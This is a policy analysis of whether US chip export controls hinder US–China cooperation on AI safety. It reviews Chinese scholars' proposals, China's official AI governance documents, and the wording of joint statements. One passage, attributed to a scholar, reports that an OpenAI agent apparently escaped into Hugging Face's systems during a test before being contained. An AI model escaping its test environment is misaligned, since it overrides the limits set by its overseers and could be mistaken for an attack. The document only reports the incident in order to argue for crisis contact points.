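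How much this matters depends on the kind of safety work, because the costs differ enormously. Testing a finished model mostly means running it. If a laboratory puts 10,000 dangerous questions to its model and gets answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the answers total 20 million tokens and cost $100 at five dollars per million. Testing an agent that works on a task for hours costs far more, especially since testers have to repeat each task many times. But training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any plausible amount of testing.

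A chip shortage could, however, seriously hinder research on how to make models safer, because this work competes directly with product development for chips. To test whether a new training method produces a more honest model, a team has to train several versions, ideally at full size, and compare them. Studying what happens inside the largest models also takes many chips.

Chinese institutions do publish safety tests despite the controls. Xinhua Silk Road describes students from three Shanghai universities "red-teaming" large models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, or deliberately attacking them to find their faults. An algorithm searches for and rewrites trick questions, and specialists refine them. One question asked about the geography of the Azkaban Desert in central Africa, and the models did not notice that no such desert exists. This work needs clever students and many questions, but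 not a large stock of Nvidia's best chips. In July 2025 the same laboratory published a much more ambitious study of leading models, covering dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory concluded that none of the models had crossed its red lines.

A single active laboratory does not show what Chinese companies would have done with more chips. This one is a state-backed institute, so it may not face the same pressure as a start-up. The companies are a better test, but there is little public evidence on how they divide their compute.

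The American record suggests that plentiful compute does not guarantee safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI, then one of the best-supplied laboratories in the world, promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned the following May that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Competition seems to limit the resources for safety work at laboratories with many chips as well as those with few, so it is hard to blame the controls for much of the shortage in China.

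A defender of this argument could say that the controls intensify the competition. Cai describes a paradox in which each country's pursuit of a protective lead in technology leaves both less safe. A government that fears permanent exclusion from the best chips has a reason to push its companies to move fast. But she also says the restrictions failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the global frontier, and gives the example of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, though it still trails the best American models. If Chinese companies found the compute to build K3, they could have found the far smaller amount needed to test it.

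Even if the premise is true and Chinese laboratories do less safety research, they do not necessarily cooperate less. A laboratory short of chips has more to gain from sharing tests, because it need not repeat what others have done. Castro argues for shared baselines because the science of how models behave and fail "does not need to be duplicated in isolation". Of the four premises, this one has the least evidence and gives the conclusion the least support.

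### Fairness

Xie Feng has used sport to make the fairness argument for years. In 2023 he drew laughter at the Aspen Security Forum by comparing American bans on chipmaking equipment to forcing a rival to swim in "outdated swimwear" while wearing a Speedo yourself, according to China Daily's *Beijing does not want trade, tech wars*. At Harvard the following April he said that competition "must be fair" and called American sanctions bullying, according to the Chinese Embassy in the US's *What the US side is having in mind is not competition* (2024). In May 2026 he recommended competing as in a track race rather than a boxing match, in an interview with O'Connor (2026), *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and ‘Chinamaxxing’*.

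Xie sounds more conciliatory in his later remarks, and he makes his demands in a different context. He asked Washington to "completely remove the unilateral tariffs and other restrictive measures" when answering a question about trade. Asked about AI, he warned against an "Iron Curtain" and "technological enclosure", then called for dialogue, with both countries to "check brakes before setting off". He repeated the iron curtain warning after Xi's September visit to the United States, and in the same interview proposed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

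An unfair race is a complaint about competition. To turn it into a premise about safety, one has to add that safety limits would lock in the result. Whether they would depends on where the limit sits:

- If both countries agree never to train a model beyond a point that neither has reached, the leader hits the ceiling first and the follower can catch up.
- If they agree that nobody new may pass a point that only the leader has reached, the follower stays behind for good.

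The second arrangement is the one Beijing has reason to fear, and China has faced such arrangements before. It denounced the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as an attempt by the superpowers to preserve their monopoly, and tested its first bomb a year later. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. This history has probably come up in Chinese discussions of AI, though it does not prove that officials see AI the same way.

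American officials have encouraged the fear. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said around the May summit that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested in talking about guardrails. He also said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI models and spread them around the world. The Fudan research assistants quote these remarks at length, and Cai's complaint that one side writes the standards while the other submits to inspection fairly describes how they sound from Shanghai. The Foreign Ministry makes the same point in softer words, with a spokesman placing the AI dialogue within a relationship of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

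The size of China's lag matters because a freeze is easier to accept when the gap is small. The Fudan essay puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. But it also says that private investment in AI is about 23 times as high in the United States as in China. (Cai and the research assistants, who work at the same centre, cite the same Stanford report but give different counts of notable models in 2025. Her article lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models, and theirs lists 50 and 30.) A negotiator who believed the ranking could accept a freeze, but one who looked at investment, or at Cai's point that chips and compute remain scarce even when model abilities spread quickly, would expect the gap to widen again.

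The best objection to the fairness premise is that much of AI safety involves no limit on either country's abilities. Cybercriminals with a powerful model can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, and neither government gains from such attacks. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* that European and American experts at the February 2026 conference were especially worried about misuse by non-state actors. Hass and Chan note that the US Treasury made the same topic its priority before the May summit. Cai herself cites Thomas Friedman's argument that malign uses of AI are the new common threat to both countries.

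Fairness is an issue even here, because the two countries distribute their models differently. Bessent wanted a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Chinese companies mostly publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as Fu notes, while the strongest American models stay on their makers' servers. A strict rule to keep powerful models from non-state actors would therefore disrupt the Chinese industry's main strategy but barely affect the leading American companies. Fu debated open models in Paris with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worried that bad actors could misuse them. She answered that openness lets people find faults sooner, and by her account he conceded that it made problems easier to identify.

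So the fairness premise is a serious objection to any rule on releasing models, including one that looks neutral, but it does not apply to warnings about accidents or a joint effort against AI-enabled fraud.

### What the scholars propose now

Xiao, Sun and Cai all recommend starting to cooperate while the controls are in place. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun 2026) does not mention chip controls. Cai makes her suggestions in her May article and August interview, and Xiao makes hers in her May and September articles.

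| Area | Xiao | Sun | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and crises | Emergency contact points between agencies, which could grow into a crisis channel | No specific proposal | Incident reports, early warnings and crisis communication |
| Testing | A regular technical working group on evaluation, testing before release and incident reporting | Shared ways to classify and assess risks | Common evaluation methods and terms, without access to weights or training data |
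| Cyber and biological misuse | Protected categories of infrastructure; voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities | Joint work on biosecurity, terrorist use and deepfakes | No AI attacks on hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities; standards for testing dangerous biological abilities |
| Military | Confidence-building on military AI and cyber stability | Ask Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons; agree red lines | Reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons |
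| Society and development | Children, jobs and education | Jobs and retraining; UN pilot projects on climate, health and farming | Public health, climate and disaster warning; help for developing countries |

Sun's military proposals are the most detailed. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he would have experts break a nuclear conflict down into individual decisions and work out where AI adds danger. He would also extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, starting in unofficial dialogues because the two sides would first have to define which weapons count. His interest in developing countries goes back at least to *Aiding one and all* (Sun and Sun, 2024), which urges China and the United States to help those countries with AI while improving their own risk assessment.

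Xiao argues for contact points by citing an accident. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform, and people contained it with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. She worries that the next such event could look like an attack, and that a government with little time and little trust might retaliate. She also says that Beijing has not set out a public agenda for the dialogue and has let Washington shape it, which is unusually direct criticism from a state university.

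Of the three scholars, only Xiao says anything specific about the timing of restrictions. She asks both governments to avoid new rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", but does not ask them to end existing ones. She also wants researchers to be able to meet, in third countries if necessary, without fearing later trouble with visas or regulators for attending.

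That is a small request, but Washington may not have met it, since the November rule on rented computing came out just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Shallower cooperation, or none until the controls end

The four premises support the modest conclusion, though unevenly. Distrust discourages the two countries from sharing what their laboratories know about dangerous AI capabilities. Suspicion of a pretext rules out inspections that only one side can demand, and worries about fairness make it hard to agree on binding limits and rules for releasing models. The objections don't prevent shallower cooperation, such as a phone line for accidents, an exchange of testing methods, or a shared list of hospitals and power grids that neither side will attack.

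The case for refusing all cooperation until the controls end needs a further premise, that China would lose less by refusing than by cooperating a little. That might be true if refusal forced Washington to ease the controls, or if even a narrow exchange gave away something valuable. None of these authors argues either point. Xiao writes that if the two countries abandoned all cooperation on AI, neither would be safer and the risk of wider instability could grow. Cai says that acknowledging competition "is not a rejection of cooperation".

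The Fudan research assistants use the strongest language on chips, which they made a test of sincerity. Yet even they think broad cooperation on AI is possible in specific areas, though the conditions for comprehensive cooperation are lacking. They expect slow, technical consultations on chips and no sweeping relaxation of controls.

CICIR's May 2026 essay makes refusing to cooperate even harder to justify. CICIR argues that only China and the United States can lead the response to a loss of control over AI. If that is right, a Chinese boycott would leave nobody to lead it. The dangers the essay covers include nuclear, biological and financial ones, according to the summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which mentions no argument about chips. Wang Yi said something similar in public in October, telling his American visitors that the two countries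 had "the capability and the responsibility" to govern AI well, according to Xinhua.

It is much harder to say how much the controls reduce the depth of cooperation, because the two countries would keep some things from each other anyway. Cai does not expect cooperation soon on core model abilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses. Sun blames the limits on nuclear talks on secrecy, the difficulty of verification and a lack of strategic trust. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would not hand their training data to American competitors, and the Pentagon would not open its systems to Chinese inspectors. The controls have deepened a rivalry that already worried Fu. In 2019, three years before the first controls on AI chips, she told Henry Kissinger that machines were likely to gain the upper hand if countries remained at odds.

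Cai's interview is some evidence that the people who write moderate articles for *Foreign Policy* and China Daily are no less accommodating at home. She gave it to Guancha, a nationalist site with a Chinese readership, and it was largely about American pressure on China's technology industry. Asked where the two countries could cooperate, she still named testing, incident notification and human control over nuclear weapons, much as she had for China Daily's foreign readers in May.

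## Access and capacity-building in China's own AI governance documents

China's official documents are stronger evidence of what Beijing wants than scholars' arguments, which no ministry has to defend. China has published a series of these documents on AI governance since October 2023, and three kinds of wording recur in them. Access language asserts that all countries have a right to AI technology, or asks for a share in it. Capacity-building means helping other countries, mostly developing ones, acquire the skills, infrastructure and models to use AI. Anti-sanction language condemns technology monopolies, exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures", a common UN term for economic sanctions that countries impose without the Security Council's authority.

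The documents discuss access and capacity-building alongside safety. None explicitly makes cooperation on safety conditional on access to technology, whether with an "only if" or by tying a promise on safety to a demand for chips, though a speech by Wang Yi comes close. If Beijing were setting that condition, one would expect the documents to state it.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

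Xi Jinping announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, held in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023 for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published its second round of chip rules on the 17th. Chinese officials must have drafted the Initiative before then, but they had had a year to object to the first round.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Foreign Ministry in 2023, states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or social system. In it, China opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The document does not mention chips, but the supply chain remark very likely refers mainly to them.

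The next paragraph, on safety, covers testing AI systems according to their level of risk and ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". Nothing connects it to the complaint before it, because the text is a list in which most paragraphs open with "We should" and none refers back to another. The only conditional phrase makes the development of AI depend on safety. China wants countries to develop AI "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning the security of society. Western diplomats would worry about the opposite condition, one that made safety depend on development.

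The Initiative calls to "put equal emphasis on development and security". A Chinese negotiator could cite this to argue that an agreement containing only limits would be lopsided. That would be a fair reading of the text, but the phrase describes a balance to aim for and doesn't commit China to refusing such an agreement.

### The Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024

Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the United Nations in New York on 25 September 2024, almost three months after the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the same subject. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer reproduces the plan's English text on his blog, in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (Backer, 2025).

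The plan has five goals, and safety comes fifth, after infrastructure, industrial uses, training and data. China proposes risk assessment standards under the UN that "take into account the interests of developing countries". The plan also lists ten actions by China, including joint laboratories, ten workshops by the end of 2025, and sharing its methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI. China is therefore offering to teach safety testing. The plan contains no complaints about monopolies, blocs or sanctions. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, sent it to the General Assembly with a polite letter dated 15 October 2024.

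Wang (2024) was less polite in the speech that launched it, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. He said that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate", and that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony". He also listed ethics, safety, standards, capacity-building and institutions as the parts of AI governance, and said that "a biased or selective approach is neither advisable nor feasible."

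This principle is the closest the official record comes to a condition. An official could cite it to reject a pact that covered only safety, because such a pact would address what rich countries care about but omit the help poor countries want. That help would be capacity-building in developing countries, not chips for Chinese companies. Wang also did not apply the principle to Washington, since only a month earlier he had agreed with Jake Sullivan to a second round of AI talks, with no promise of help for anyone.

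### The Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every summer, issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Foreign Ministry published in full. The thirteen-point plan omits the harshest language of the 2023 Initiative, which objected to monopolies and coercive measures. Instead, a passage about promoting innovation calls for efforts to "reduce and remove technology barriers", without saying who created them.

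The fifth point calls for the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some technology is sensitive and need not flow. This small concession gives American officials an opening, though they would draw the line between sensitive and non-sensitive technology in a very different place. The plan does not define either term.

The tenth point covers safety and proposes a system to test AI, shared information about threats and arrangements for emergencies. The twelfth, on capacity-building, combines safety and access in one sentence. It encourages leading AI countries to help developing ones by building infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and creating platforms through which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Such platforms would help Chinese companies, which would like foreign regulators to accept tests done in China. Safety is therefore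 among the goods that countries would share, and no country has to supply chips in return.

The milder tone probably reflects the occasion more than a change of mind. A host wants its foreign guests to be comfortable with a document issued in the conference's name. Speakers had more latitude, and the premier, Li Qiang, warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China also kept using the older wording. When a UN commission on science and technology asked for contributions on AI that November, the Chinese government submitted the 2023 Initiative as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

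### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a new international body at the 2025 conference. Xinhua's first report, *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), described it as a response to "the call of the Global South" and said China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters.

Within a year, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. China's Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups, so it could in principle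 create a working group on safety and invite Western governments as observers.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "increasing access to AI technologies and services" among the organisation's objectives, directly before promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The two aims have equal standing, as in the earlier documents. The ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention export controls or any limit that members accept on the AI they build.

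Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela are among the founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's Foreign Ministry also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blogger's account of a Foreign Ministry briefing, reports that China's legislature had ratified the agreement by November. It also reports that a ministry spokesperson counted 38 founding members and promised a focus on capacity-building in the Global South.

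### Xi's speech and the July 2026 conference

The day after the signing, Xi opened the 2026 conference with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In one paragraph, he called for early warning systems, complained about the overstretching of national security, and opposed putting one country's security above that of others.

The 2023 Initiative places the objection alongside the safety provisions without linking them. Xi joins them with the words "in the meantime", which add a second demand without making the first conditional on it. The placement still matters, because anyone who quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control can be reminded that he objected to American policy in the same passage.

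The speech was also his most serious on safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it contains his first known reference specifically to the loss of control of AI. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to give safety "a dutiful nod" near the end of a speech. She thinks safety gets more attention now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, because a country that wants to lead on AI has to address what worries others. If so, Beijing's interest in safety rose while the chip controls were still in place.

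Xi then made three pledges to developing countries:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with six groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
- a Chinese AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries

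If China divided the places in its training pledge equally among the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get fewer than 40 over the five years.

Officials published two more plans that day. The state economic planner's plan contains eight initiatives, including one on "inclusive access to AI computing power" and another on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Trivium China, a consultancy, calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list" in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), though the planner did not name the organisation. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the other plan, issued under the industry ministry's guidance, covers AI ethics and includes risk prevention matched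 to the level of risk.

Chinese commentators also spoke of new AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These are probably the countries that signed the organisation's founding agreement with China on the first day, not parties to separate deals.

China did not make any of this a condition for talking to the United States. In September a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new US–China dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, but he also called exchanges with the Americans "an important pathway towards AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua. He took the phrase "for good and for all" from the title of the capacity-building plan.

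### The older bargain of restraint for access

Diplomats have linked safety to technology much more strictly before, in arms control treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept international inspections (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

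Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country has the right to peaceful nuclear energy only "in conformity with" the articles that forbid the spread of nuclear weapons, so a country that builds a bomb loses its claim to help with reactors. China's AI documents contain no comparable condition on access to AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar clause. Its members give up biological weapons entirely, and Article X repeats the promise of the "fullest possible exchange", here of biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes. It also requires members to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. The convention has no inspectors, so the bargain depends much more on trust.

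Even these treaties did not end export controls. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell. In 1985 another set of exporters formed the Australia Group to control the ingredients of chemical and, later, biological weapons. Developing countries have complained ever since that these groups breach the treaties' promise of exchange. The exporters reply that they refuse risky sales to keep their own promise not to help others get weapons.

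China took the complaint to the General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution on "peaceful uses in the context of international security". The Assembly noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persisted, and urged governments to promote trade in technology for peaceful purposes without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations. It adopted the resolution that December. Of the UN's 193 members, 78 voted for it, 53 voted against, and the rest abstained or did not vote. The opponents included the United States and most European governments, which belong to the multilateral export control groups.

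Chinese diplomats have since raised AI in weapons-treaty settings. When China circulated its 2023 Initiative at the UN, it listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the relevant agenda items (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). A year later, China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said the resolution on capacity-building responded to developing countries' wish to develop AI as equals and use it peacefully (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, 2024). Delegates would have recognised "peaceful use" as a term from the weapons treaties.

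### Where AI differs

The vocabulary is borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, but no treaty obliges any country to refrain from building or spreading dangerous AI. The closest thing to an AI treaty, a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024, protects human rights and democracy, and China has not signed it. A country that has kept its Non-Proliferation Treaty promises and admitted inspectors can demand that others honour Article IV. China has not promised any restraint in exchange for chips, so it cannot make that argument and has to base its claim to access on fairness alone.

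The United States has no treaty behind its position either. It accuses China of using AI for military purposes, but that use does not breach any international commitment China has made. The US chip rules also have no provision for easing controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, so a Chinese official who wanted to gain access through restraint would not know what to offer.

An AI treaty modeled on nuclear treaties would be much harder to verify. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which is a good guide to whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb. A cluster of AI chips can train a model for hospitals one month and one for cyberattacks the next, and the two look the same from outside the building.

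It is unclear which side of the bargain China would be on. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, and it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. In AI it supplies models and training to poorer countries while trying to buy better chips from the United States. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, writes in its forum that China's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained. Under a treaty that granted access to countries without advanced AI, China might well be expected to help provide it.

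### What developing countries want, and what they have received

Demand for AI access and capacity-building is real and did not originate with China. In his 2025 report on financing AI capacity-building, Guterres warns that many countries may become mere consumers of AI that others design, or suppliers of resources to those who do. He told the Shanghai conference that investment pours into AI while many developing countries "receive just a trickle", according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing countries, similarly fears that African countries will end up without digital industries of their own and dependent on external platforms and models (South Centre, 2025).

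By Wang's count, 143 countries co-sponsored the 2024 resolution on capacity-building. South Centre (2024), an analysis from that August, mentions "over 27 developing countries", perhaps from an earlier list of sponsors. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends for cooperation on capacity-building, which holds seminars and other events. According to Singer, it has eighty members, some of them UN bodies. The new organisation in Shanghai has 38 members. Fewer countries seem to take part when more commitment is required, though the Shanghai organisation is only months old and more may join.

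It is harder to establish what help has arrived. Wang said that nearly 40 countries took part in the first workshop, in Shanghai in 2024. He promised ten workshops by the end of 2025, but the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, refers to "several". It also mentions joint education programmes and technology shared through open-source communities. The state planner has published ten case studies of cooperation abroad, its third annual collection, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Chinese institutions chose and described all these examples, and no independent body has assessed the results.

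China's largest contribution is probably the open models that its companies publish, which don't depend on any of these programmes. A university in Nairobi, for example, gains more from those models than from a two-week seminar.

### The case that it is a coalition against the controls

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China accepts that the offer is attractive, but in the DigiChina forum she calls the new organisation a "deliberate counterweight" to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto China's AI stack (its chips, cloud services and models). She thinks Beijing is betting that countries that cannot afford the best American models, and had no say in Western institutions, will prefer an institution in Shanghai. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes that it is working.

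Other sources tie access more directly to chips. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path of open-source development with an American one "centred on export controls". Asia Times quotes the columnist Chen Xia, who names access to technology and the easing of export controls as issues that China "truly cares about" in its talks with Washington. Chen doesn't speak for the government, but few people in Beijing would disagree with this view.

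The wording of the documents also suits China better than most of the countries it speaks for. A lack of money, electricity and trained engineers keeps AI out of Malawi and Laos, rather than American chip rules. The main exception was a January 2025 rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration scrapped it that May, before it took effect. Russia, Cuba and Iran do have reason to object to unilateral coercive measures, because they have been under American sanctions for years. For Brazil or Indonesia, joining has few downsides and may bring training and investment, so membership is weak evidence that they share Beijing's complaint about chips.

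A government can sincerely want to help poorer countries and also want their support, as American governments did throughout the Cold War. What China does with its own technology will be better evidence of its motives than its declarations. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open-source models because of the risks or to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If it does, Chinese officials will have to explain to those countries why this is not overstretching national security.

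China's promise to widen access to computing power will be its hardest to keep. Wang Yexu and Jiang Junji of Fudan University put computing power first among the advantages that a few countries and companies hold. China's own developers are short of advanced chips, and the country can hardly send many abroad while the US controls last. Developing countries that rely on China for computing power would have their own reason to want the controls eased.

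## How wording against sanctions fares in jointly agreed texts

Jointly agreed texts show which Chinese complaints other governments share and which ones Beijing will give up to get an agreement. Chinese diplomats have put language from the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative into several joint texts on AI, but its wording against sanctions is rarely kept intact.

### What the stock phrases refer to

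The General Assembly regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", or sanctions without the Security Council's backing, although Western governments vote against doing so. China and Russia think such measures also weaken the Council. In a May 2025 declaration on international law, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, they argue that states adding their own measures to the Council's sanctions "can defeat the objects and purposes" of those sanctions.

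The chip controls are certainly unilateral, but it is less clear that they are coercive. In a 1970 declaration on relations between states, the UN General Assembly described coercion as pressure meant to make another state subordinate its sovereign rights and to secure advantages from it. A coercive sanction usually comes with a demand, such as ending a war. The United States has attached no demand to the chip controls, because it just doesn't want China to have the best chips. Chinese officials can answer that the advantage the United States secures is keeping a rival behind.

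When Chinese officials use the phrase "technological monopoly" about AI, they mostly mean a state that uses its technical lead to hold others back, but officials in developing countries may think first of a few very large American companies. This ambiguity is useful because a government that would not criticise Washington might still agree to a sentence about concentrated power.

"Exclusive groups" can mean the governments that coordinate limits on chipmaking tools, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, or AI bodies with only Western members. "Exclusive" also appears in complaints about military alliances, so the meaning depends on the surrounding sentence.

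"Overstretching national security" means treating ordinary trade as a security threat. Chinese leaders use the phrase in speeches, as Xi did in Shanghai in July 2026. It is harder to agree on in joint texts than the other phrases because almost every government, including China's, wants broad freedom to decide what counts as a security matter.

### From the strongest wording to none

China and Russia issue a long joint statement at each annual summit, and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 statements all have a passage on AI. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, published a separate statement on AI in July 2025. At the UN, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and the Chinese-led one on capacity-building that July. The Shanghai Declaration came out three days after that, at the World AI Conference. The oldest text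 is the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The newest are the separate lists of agreed points that Beijing and Washington published after Xi's state visit in September 2026.

The table ranks them by how directly they accuse anyone of holding back other countries' AI.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Closest wording to a complaint about sanctions |
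|---|---|---|
| China–Russia statement, May 2024 | China, Russia | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
| China–Russia statement, May 2025 | China, Russia | Malicious disruption of the AI supply chain; AI as a tool of hegemony |
| China–Russia statement, May 2026 | China, Russia | AI as "a geopolitical tool to maintain a dominant position" |
| BRICS statement on AI, July 2025 | BRICS leaders | Access to "critical components"; avoiding "barriers to global AI development and supply chains" |
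| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | General Assembly, by consensus | "actions inconsistent with international law"; a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Conference text, no list of signatories | A promise to avoid technical barriers |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | General Assembly, by consensus | None; help for developing countries |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None; support for capacity-building |
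| US and Chinese lists, September 2026 | United States, China | None in the AI item |

### With Russia, the full complaint and then less of it

Xi and Vladimir Putin signed the 2024 statement in Beijing on 16 May, two days after Chinese and American officials met in Geneva. The Chinese readout from Geneva had only one sentence of complaint, but Xi could use China's full wording against sanctions in the statement with Putin. In the English version, which the two countries' UN ambassadors circulated as *Letter dated 4 June 2024* (Fu and Nebenzia, 2024), China and Russia oppose using monopolies and coercive measures to "maliciously obstruct the development of AI in other countries". This is nearly the same sentence as in the Initiative, with "maliciously" added.

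The statement also contains most of the related phrases, though not in the passage on AI. China and Russia oppose the "politicization and weaponization of non-proliferation export controls", which is the closest they come to complaining that the concept of national security is overstretched. They reject "small yard, high fence" barriers, quoting the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a few technologies. Their objection to "closed and exclusive bloc structures" concerns military alliances in Asia. In the AI passage they agree to cooperate on security and governance, and the passage ends with the complaint about monopolies.

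A year later the AI wording was less specific. The 2025 statement opposed the use of AI to maintain hegemony and the malicious disruption of the AI supply chain, according to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025). Xinhua's summary does not mention coercive measures. The statement's trade passage still attacked the "abuse of export control", as China Daily reported.

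By May 2026 the AI sentence that the Russian state news agency TASS quoted in *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance* no longer mentioned the supply chain. It objected only to "individual states" using AI to stay dominant. China and Russia kept the older phrase for a trade document from the same week, in which they promised to "jointly resist unilateral coercive measures and trade protectionism", according to Xinhua (2026).

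Russia and China still had reason to object to sanctions in 2026. Russia has been under much broader technology sanctions than China since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Washington still controlled chip exports. Chinese officials may have wanted a milder text because Putin arrived in Beijing less than a week after Trump had left. But they had not softened the 2024 statement, which came two days after the US-China talks in Geneva. The 2026 statement may have had a calmer tone throughout. The newsletter post *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence* describes a similar change on satellite internet, where the two countries denounced interference in 2025 but discussed cooperation in 2026.

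### BRICS

BRICS is a good test because its members include Russia and Iran, which have strong reasons to resent American sanctions. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the general text its leaders adopted at their summit on 6 and 7 July, condemns "unilateral coercive measures" contrary to international law. The separate AI statement they issued at the same summit does not contain the phrase.

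The drafters kept much of the substance. They wrote that all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", and they called for cooperation to ease access to "critical components", which in AI almost certainly means chips. They wanted to avoid barriers to supply chains but did not say who creates them. They also turned the complaint about monopoly into a warning about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They warned that it could create new forms of technological dependence if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors", which could mean countries or companies.

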